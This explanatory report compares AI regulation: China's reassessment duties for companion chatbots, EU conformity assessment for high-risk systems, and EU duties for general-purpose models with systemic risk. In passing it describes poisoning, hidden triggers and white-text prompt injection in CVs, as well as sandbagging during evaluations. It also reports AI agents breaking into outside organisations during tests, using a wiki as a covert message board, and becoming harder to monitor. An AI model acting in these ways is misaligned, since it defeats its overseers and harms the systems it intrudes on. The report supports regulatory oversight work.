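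The check has gaps. A store can confirm that a report exists but cannot judge its quality, and the measures do not specify what proof the developer must show or require anyone to publish the reports. A store sees when a developer submits a new version of the app, but the model usually runs on the provider's servers, where the developer can replace it without updating the app. Companions that people use through a website may never pass through a store.

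### A companion app in its first year

Suppose a start-up releases a companion app that attracts 20,000 users. The start-up then adds voice and replaces the underlying model, and the app passes 100,000 monthly active users.

| Step | Trigger | Is a new report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch with 20,000 users | Launch | Yes, since there is no minimum size |
| Voice conversations | Added function | Almost certainly |
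| New underlying model | Major change through new technology | Only if the change to the service is major |
| 100,000 monthly active users | User numbers | Yes, even if the service is otherwise the same |

The new model is the difficult case, and may well be the most important of the four. A different model can respond quite differently to a suicidal user even though the app looks the same. The start-up has to decide for itself whether the change is major, and could sensibly do so by running the same set of crisis conversations through both models and comparing the results. If the new model misses cases that the old one caught, the start-up would struggle to call the change minor, and should fix the fault before release however it classifies the change.

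The text lists the two user thresholds in one item, joined by "or", so it is unclear whether an app that has already reported at 100,000 monthly active users must report again at 1 million registered users. There is no higher threshold, so an app could go from 100,000 monthly users to 50 million without growth triggering another assessment, although officials could still ask for one.

### Enforcement since July

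The largest platforms closed their custom chatbot features before anyone could penalise them. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on June 30, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed on July 15. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) explains that these chatbots, which news reports often called "agents", were characters for role-play and conversation, not programs that book travel or shop. Xue attributed the closures to the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the rules. Zhang said the platforms closed the feature because users had created so many characters that they could hardly check each one.

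In February, Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft could bring significant new compliance burdens. The tighter rules also distressed some users. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a user who cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend.

Smaller apps also changed, some before the measures applied. Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps in the spring and found youth modes that users could skip with one tap. After its report, a district cyberspace office in Hangzhou had the app EchoMe taken down in May, and it had not returned by July 21. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service in May to make changes and later asked users to confirm their age. The newspaper still found sexually suggestive characters on a third app after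 July 15.

On July 20 the Cyberspace Administration announced that a national campaign was targeting AI software with harmful characters and vulgar output. Tian Feng, a technology commentator quoted by the newspaper, said 14,000 rule-breaking custom chatbots had been removed in Shanghai. People's Daily Online's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported on September 2 that the second stage of the campaign covered harm to minors, false information, violent or vulgar content, and impersonation. These actions concern what chatbots produced and who was allowed to use them. None was reported as a penalty for a missing assessment, so the assessment duty has not yet been publicly tested.

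### Do user numbers measure risk?

When a chatbot has more users, a fault can hurt more people, and rare faults are more likely to show up. Suppose a chatbot seriously mishandles a crisis for one user in 50,000 each month. With 20,000 users, the chance of at least one case in a month is about 33%. With 100,000 users, it is about 86%. So a provider that reassesses at the threshold is much more likely to have real failures to learn from, if it notices them.

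But the danger of a companion chatbot depends heavily on who uses it and for how long. An app with 90,000 monthly users who each spend two hours a day with it would account for 180,000 hours of conversation a day. An app with 150,000 monthly users who each spend five minutes a day would account for only 12,500 hours, yet only this larger app would reach the threshold. The smaller app would seem even more dangerous if most of its users were lonely teenagers.

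In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the measures identify vulnerable users in a one-dimensional way. They want the rules to consider a user's mental condition and to require risk testing in advance. Considering mental condition fits the problem better than using age alone, since an adult in a depressive episode may be at greater risk than a cheerful 16-year-old. But it would also push companies to collect and infer more about their users' mental health, some of the most sensitive information they could hold.

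User numbers work reasonably well for deciding when a service needs a second assessment, because every service already owed a first one at launch, but they are a poor way to rank services by danger. Hours of use and the share of young users would be better additional triggers, and providers must already report time spent and age profile. The number of detected crises would be a worse measure, because a provider with a weak detector would record fewer crises and seem safer.

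## The EU: conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems

The European Union classifies an AI system as high-risk based on its purpose. Under the AI Act, which became law in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must show before launch that the system meets the Act's requirements, and again after any substantial modification. Most providers will do this assessment themselves. Outside assessors are involved mainly with biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval.

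Providers are not yet required to complete this assessment. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed the high-risk rules and changed several of them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the new wording.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, one way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is through product law. The system must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU product law listed in Annex I, and that law must require a third party to assess the product. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

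The amended article excludes software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a lift, a program that shortens waiting times would probably be excluded, but one that decides when the doors may close would not. Cars and aircraft, which are covered by Section B of Annex I, remain almost entirely outside the Act, and any AI requirements for them are set through the laws specific to those products.

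A system also counts as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile people are never exempt.

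The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but authorities see the reasons only if they ask. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption skips the whole assessment, and the database entry may be the only sign of the error. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note from June, reports that the Commission has released draft guidelines on when the exemption applies, including how to treat human oversight and interconnected systems.

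The rules for listed uses will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones, respectively. Recital 2 of the Omnibus, on the EU's legal site EUR-Lex, attributes the delays to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures.

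### The routes in Article 43

Conformity assessment depends heavily on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
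| Listed uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, when the notified-body procedure applies | A market surveillance authority, which polices products already on the market |
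| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names |

When an AI system is part of a regulated product, the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the existing product assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amended text clarifies that a high-risk classification does not by itself require third-party assessment. If a system is part of a regulated product and is also listed in Annex III, the product procedure applies.

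The overlap between product laws and the AI Act may shrink further. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the Act, so that some of the Act's duties need not apply there.

### A CV-screening tool

Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs falls under Annex III, which lists employment. It does not qualify for the exemption because predicting how well someone will work is profiling. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify.

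The company must analyse the risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and test the software against metrics and thresholds set in advance. It writes the technical documentation and sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and changes. It then follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI, checking that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the documentation shows the software meets the requirements, and that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

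The company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules), registers the software and starts selling. No outsider has to read the file first. A lack of standards makes the work harder but does not change the procedure.

An employer might instead set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. Because this purpose is high-risk, the employer can become the provider under Article 25 and be responsible for the assessment. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Many makers have good reason to include such a clause, and an employer that ignores it would have to assess the system while knowing little about how it works.

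### A remote face-recognition system

Another company sells software that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned fans. If the law allows this use, the software is a remote biometric identification system, because it identifies people at a distance without their active involvement. Annex III excludes systems that only verify an identity, such as a phone that checks whether a face belongs to its owner.

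This company could not choose internal control today because most of the standards are still missing. It would apply to a notified body, which may be in any member state. The notified body would examine the quality management system and the technical documentation, and issue certificates if both passed. The company would then sign its declaration and put the notified body's number next to the CE mark.

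If the customer is a police force, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This will often be the data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. This keeps commercial assessors from seeing sensitive police files, but the same authority may later have to find fault with a system it approved.

A system that passes the assessment can still be used unlawfully. The Act bans live face recognition by police in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing an imminent threat to life. Each use for those purposes normally needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority.

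Once standards cover all the requirements, a provider that applies them in full may assess even a police face-recognition system itself. Finishing the standards would therefore remove, for such providers, the only outside assessment that Article 43 makes compulsory for listed uses.

### What Article 15 protects against

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so it deals with both accidental faults and deliberate attacks. It names five threats:

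- **Data poisoning.** An attacker tampers with the training data, perhaps by adding mislabelled photographs so that the stadium system never recognises a particular person.
- **Model poisoning.** An attacker tampers with a ready-made component, such as a free image model containing a hidden trigger.
- **Adversarial examples, or model evasion.** An attacker designs an input to cause a mistake. A banned fan might wear patterned glasses, and an applicant might hide white text on a white page telling the CV tool to rank them first.
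- **Confidentiality attacks.** An attacker extracts private information or the model itself, for example by working out whether someone's photograph was in the training data.
- **Model flaws.** An attacker exploits a weakness in the model's design or construction.

The article requires providers to reach an "appropriate" level of security and to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. It names attacks but leaves others to set numerical pass marks, whereas China's filing standard includes them for content.

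### From legal wording to tests

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail missing from the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method must show that it meets those requirements.

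CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard, turns phrases such as "resilient against attempts" into a procedure. The provider lists what an attacker might target, identifies weaknesses and threats, and judges which risks matter. For each kind of attack, the provider selects measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and contain it. The draft also has sections on red-teaming and on testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks. It covers how much testers should assume an attacker knows, acceptance criteria, and the events that call for new tests.

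For the CV tool, a tester could put hidden instructions in 300 CVs and count how many rise in the ranking. Suppose the provider accepts a success rate of at most 1%. If all 300 attempts fail, the provider can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1%, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That result applies only to attacks like those tested, so a cleverer instruction might still succeed every time.

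The draft lets a provider use an alternative if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. It does not cover ordinary computer security, such as protecting the servers. The draft risk management standard leaves even more to the provider's judgement. *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, explains that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the standard does not specify acceptable levels. Two companies selling similar CV tools could therefore follow the same standard and accept different error rates.

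By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard was ready, EN 18286 on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to July 12 and its legal effect to October 14. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates its scope. It sets requirements for how a provider organises its work, but not for how accurate or how hard to attack a face-recognition system must be. Providers of biometric systems therefore cannot use the internal control route by applying this standard alone.

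The others listed by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, were still drafts:

| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force as a harmonised standard |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, out for comment since May |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; German consultation closed November 11 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | In development |
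| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | In development |

The cybersecurity draft went out for comment more than eight months after its target date. Its catalogue entry lists a forecast publication date of January 12, 2027. If the Commission then took about three months, as it did with EN 18286, the standard would take legal effect in April 2027, less than eight months before the first high-risk rules apply.

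CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to catch up. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote if the consultation on a draft goes well, and deal with the comments in the next edition. This saves time, but providers may have to work with a first edition that has known faults.

A non-governmental organisation also complained about who writes the standards to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to her summary, the organisation argued that big technology companies prevail on the drafting committee, and that neither the committee's membership nor its minutes are public. On November 25, 2026, she found no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).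 She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, but urged it to press for more openness. The complaint matters because these standards will largely determine what counts as adequate security and when a biometric provider can avoid an outside assessor.

### How many assessors are there?

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states had designated under the AI Act by late 2026. The European Commission must keep a public list of them, and the rules for designating them have applied since August 2025. But when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, it reported delays in designating both national authorities and assessment bodies. Organisations that already approve regulated products under other EU laws have until January 28, 2028 to apply for designation under the Act, about six months before the product rules start.

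To be designated as a notified body, an organisation must be independent of the provider and its competitors, employ people who understand the relevant systems and data, and offer no consultancy that could compromise its judgement. The Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object to the designation if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces how the choice of procedure affects the requirements assessors must meet, and identifies regulatory blind spots.

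A provider can choose its notified body, so it might look for a lenient one. Notified bodies must tell one another which certificates they have refused or withdrawn. This makes it harder for a provider to take a rejected system to another body unnoticed.

### The link with the Cyber Resilience Act

Many AI systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. Under Article 42 of the amended AI Act, a system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The maker must meet that law's requirements, including those on handling vulnerabilities, and its declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A maker that has secured its servers but ignored poisoned training data should therefore not pass. The provider still has to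 show accuracy and robustness separately.

The Cyber Resilience Act generally keeps the AI Act's assessment route, so the CV tool's maker could still assess the tool internally. But certain security-sensitive products must follow the stricter cybersecurity procedure, even if the AI Act would allow internal control. A tool that customers use only through a website may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, in which case its provider must meet Article 15 of the AI Act directly.

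The two laws start nine days apart, on December 2 and December 11, 2027, and both require competent assessors. Member states must try to have enough notified bodies for the Cyber Resilience Act by December 11, 2026, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 35 - 51)*. Bodies that assess under the two laws may compete for the same small group of specialists.

### What evidence the assessor gets

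The provider's main evidence is its technical file, which describes the system's purpose, design, data, risks and security measures, and contains signed and dated test reports. The provider must keep the file for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The quality management records show who approves changes and how often the company runs its tests. Logs record what the system did in use, and the provider must keep those it controls for at least six months.

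Under internal control, the provider collects all this evidence and also judges it. A notified body has more independent means, set out in Annex VII:

- It can have full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this, including remotely.
- It can demand more evidence or more tests from the provider, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it.
- It can examine the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

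The limit on model access protects trade secrets, but it could also slow the search for a hidden trigger. Ordinary tests may never activate the trigger, and a notified body would have to explain why those tests were not enough before it could access the model.

A notified body that is not satisfied refuses the certificate, and the provider can appeal. A provider that finds that a system already on sale breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

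The public sees much less. Most listed systems appear in the EU database, but nobody has to publish the technical file or the full test reports. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a restricted section of the database, and entries for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

### When the provider must assess again

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Such a modification is a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. Adding a feature to the CV tool that recommends employees for promotion would alter its purpose. Replacing the underlying language model could affect compliance by changing the tool's accuracy, bias and resistance to hidden instructions.

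When a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical file do not count as substantial modifications. For example, the CV tool's maker could plan to retrain it every month on new hiring data and release each version only if it passes the same tests. American regulators use the same approach for some medical devices. It is sensible for routine updates, but a vaguely worded plan could cover almost any change, and under internal control no outsider approves the plan. The European Commission intends to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could restrict such plans.

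The assessment route also determines who decides whether a change to the system requires a new assessment. A provider with a certificate must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the notified body decides. A provider that uses internal control makes the decision itself.

Certificates last up to four years for listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products, and the notified body can extend them after a reassessment. While a certificate is valid, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may retest the AI system. An assessment by internal control produces no certificate and does not expire, so the CV tool could stay on sale for ten years on its first assessment if its maker never judged a change to be substantial.

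All providers must continually collect and review data on how their systems perform in use (post-market monitoring). They must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under Article 73 of the 2024 text, providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but 10 days for a death and two for a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

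These duties work better for harms that are easy to notice, such as the failure of a surgical robot. A rejected job applicant cannot see how the CV tool ranked everyone else. Discrimination by the tool would appear only in statistics on many applicants, which the employer may hold and the provider may never see.

### Should providers assess themselves?

The provider of a CV-screening tool decides whether the tool is high-risk, how much risk is acceptable, whether the tests are good enough and whether a later change is substantial. Each time, it has a commercial reason to prefer the easier answer. The people harmed by a high-risk system's mistakes, such as job applicants and borrowers, usually did not choose the system and cannot inspect it.

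For now, biometric systems get an outside assessor, but software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place does not. This difference is hard to justify by harm alone, because being wrongly stopped at a stadium and being rejected by every employer that uses the same faulty software are both serious.

Defenders of self-assessment can argue that an outside review adds a fee and a delay, which are harder on a start-up with one product than on a large company with a compliance department. A stronger argument is that there may be too few assessors. Suppose 5,000 listed systems needed an outside assessment, and 20 notified bodies could each complete 50 a year. Clearing the queue would take five years, during which providers would either keep useful systems off the market or press assessors to hurry. A rushed outside assessment might be worse than a careful internal one, because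 people would assume from the certificate that more checking had taken place than actually had.

The Act also relies on market surveillance. A provider signs a declaration, takes legal responsibility for it and must hand over its documentation and available logs when an authority gives a reason for asking. This is a deterrent if authorities ask often enough. Unlike Chinese officials, who review every filing, a European authority may never open a given file. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported domestic criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of AI Act enforcement. The delays in naming national authorities also point to weak enforcement.

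Requiring a notified body to assess every listed use would probably fail at present because these bodies lack the capacity. Relying on complaints would not work well either, since many victims will never know that software harmed them. Authorities could instead pick providers' files at random each year and repeat some of the tests. This would need far fewer specialists than checking every system, and every provider would know that its file might be read. The results would also help the Commission decide whether to extend notified-body assessment to other listed uses. Article 43 lets it do so without a new law, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough assessors exist.

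## The EU: evaluating general-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act's high-risk categories depend on a system's purpose, so they don't suit general-purpose models. A fault in one such model can reach thousands of other companies' products at once. For the most capable models, the Act therefore places duties on the model's provider, regardless of what customers build with it. The provider must test the model for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These duties already apply, unlike the rules for high-risk systems, which have been postponed.

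### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes specifically from a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that at least match those of the leading models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through products that use the model.

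A general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways, according to *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

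A common way to estimate the computation in advance is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. Doubling the weights to 200 billion raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

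A better training method can produce the same abilities with less computation, so a dangerous model can fall below the EU's training-computation threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, which subjects its provider to the same duties. Open-source models get no exemption from these duties, and providers must notify the Commission when they develop a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

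### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

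The article doesn't specify tests or pass marks. The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which CSET called the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55, and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance under Article 55(2). Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

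### From a list of dangers to a decision

A signatory first writes a framework that sets out how it will judge and control risks. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, is a template that draws mainly on the Code and partly on California's frontier AI law.

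The company must then **identify the risks**. Four are compulsory for every model:

- helping someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack
- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks, such as those to public mental health, privacy or democratic processes. It writes scenarios for each risk it finds. A scenario for biological weapons might involve a person with a biology degree but no laboratory experience who asks the model for help producing a virus.

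Next, the company **sets acceptance levels**. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability and describe the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The Code lets the company decide how high to set each tier.

Then it **evaluates the model**. In the biology example, the company could recruit volunteers without laboratory experience, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how many complete a harmless task that needs similar skills. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model underperforms because it has detected a test. Where appropriate, they get a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate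 for most evaluations.

Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate". If the risk is unacceptable, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards or holding the model back, and then assess the risk again.

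### Securing the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters and train away its refusals. A signatory must therefore name the attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and outside criminals. The Code describes the criminals as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Government hackers can have far more money and time, but the Code does not name them, so a company must defend against them only if it counts them among its "other expected threat actors".

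Required measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks on staff and limits on who can access the model. A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. The model counts as a possible insider threat, so the provider must run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to reduce the risk that it copies itself to an outside system.

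A model is exempt from these measures if it is less capable than a model that anyone can already download. This makes sense for protection against theft, since a thief would gain little, but the exemption also covers the sandbox, and a weaker model can still do damage if it gets out of a test environment.

### What the model report contains

The company puts the results in a Safety and Security Model Report, which must explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would make it unacceptable. Those conditions are especially useful to regulators because they give them something definite to watch for. The report also contains the evaluation results and methods, the safeguards and their known limits, any available reports from outsiders, and plans for developing the model over the next six months.

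For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five can easily miss a serious problem. Suppose a crashed tool spoiled 10% of the test runs and made the model look less capable than it is. Five random samples would include at least one spoiled run only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), while 30 samples would do so about 96% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples and has good reason to do so routinely.

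The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version. No official has to approve the model before release, so the AI Office may start reading the report after the public has begun using the model. The public sees at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

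### When outsiders must test the model

The first draft of the Code, described in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, called for bodies such as the AI Office and third-party evaluators to test models independently before release. The final text requires companies, with two exceptions, to use qualified independent external evaluators in addition to their own testers, but it does not make the AI Office one of those evaluators.

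A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must not raise any materially different risk scenario. This exception will rarely help a company whose new model is the most capable yet. But the reference model can be one that went on the market before the Code appeared, so it may never have gone through the Code's full assessment.

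The other exception applies if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but it can still release the model. This exception could matter a great deal because so few specialists are available, and a company could make a failed search more likely by starting late or offering poor terms. The model report must justify the use of either exception, so the AI Office can at least challenge it.

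An independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The Code does not specify whether an evaluator paid by the provider can qualify. The duty to obtain outside review of security is weaker, since it applies only where the provider's own expertise is inadequate.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

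### Keeping the report current

Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or counts as similarly safe, or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. They also review the framework at least once a year.

An earlier update is due when something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk. The cause could be further training, access to new tools, or more computation for each answer. It could also come from outside the company, such as a near miss with a similar model or a better testing method that casts doubt on old results. This trigger is broader than those in Chinese rules and the EU's high-risk rules, which rely mainly on changes to the provider's own product. If the company's own change to the model requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing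 the change. As elsewhere, the company is usually the first to judge whether a change is material.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
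| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm. It sends further reports at least every four weeks and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies meet these deadlines. On September 5, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report but would not say when the report had arrived (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks.

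### What the AI Office can do

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Cornelißen sets out the main powers by article:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
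| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others evaluate it, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a company that gives misleading or incomplete answers to a formal request, or refuses access to a model. Before issuing an order under Article 93, it usually holds talks with the company. The company can offer commitments during these talks, and the Commission can make them binding.

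The power to evaluate models matters most for the quality of the evidence, because it frees the AI Office from relying on the company's own tests. Evaluation requires specialists, and the unit responsible for it has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

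### The powers in use

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

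By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether the Commission used Article 92 to get access to them. On September 11, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases".

In October the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new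 frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A European Commission spokesperson, however, said that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

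A case against either company would have to deal with the Act's research exemption. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing. But Article 55 expressly requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have little power over a model in the months before release, when its safeguards may be weakest and nobody yet knows what it can do.

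### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose two companies test whether their models help novices make biological weapons. One company's framework requires strong safeguards once a model doubles a novice's success rate on a test task, and the other's requires them only once the rate rises fivefold. If both companies build models that triple the rate, the first must add the safeguards before release, but the second can release without them. Both tiers are measurable, and both companies have followed their own frameworks. Unless the AI Office objects to one of the tiers, the public will be less protected from the second model than from the first, even though the two models have the same ability.

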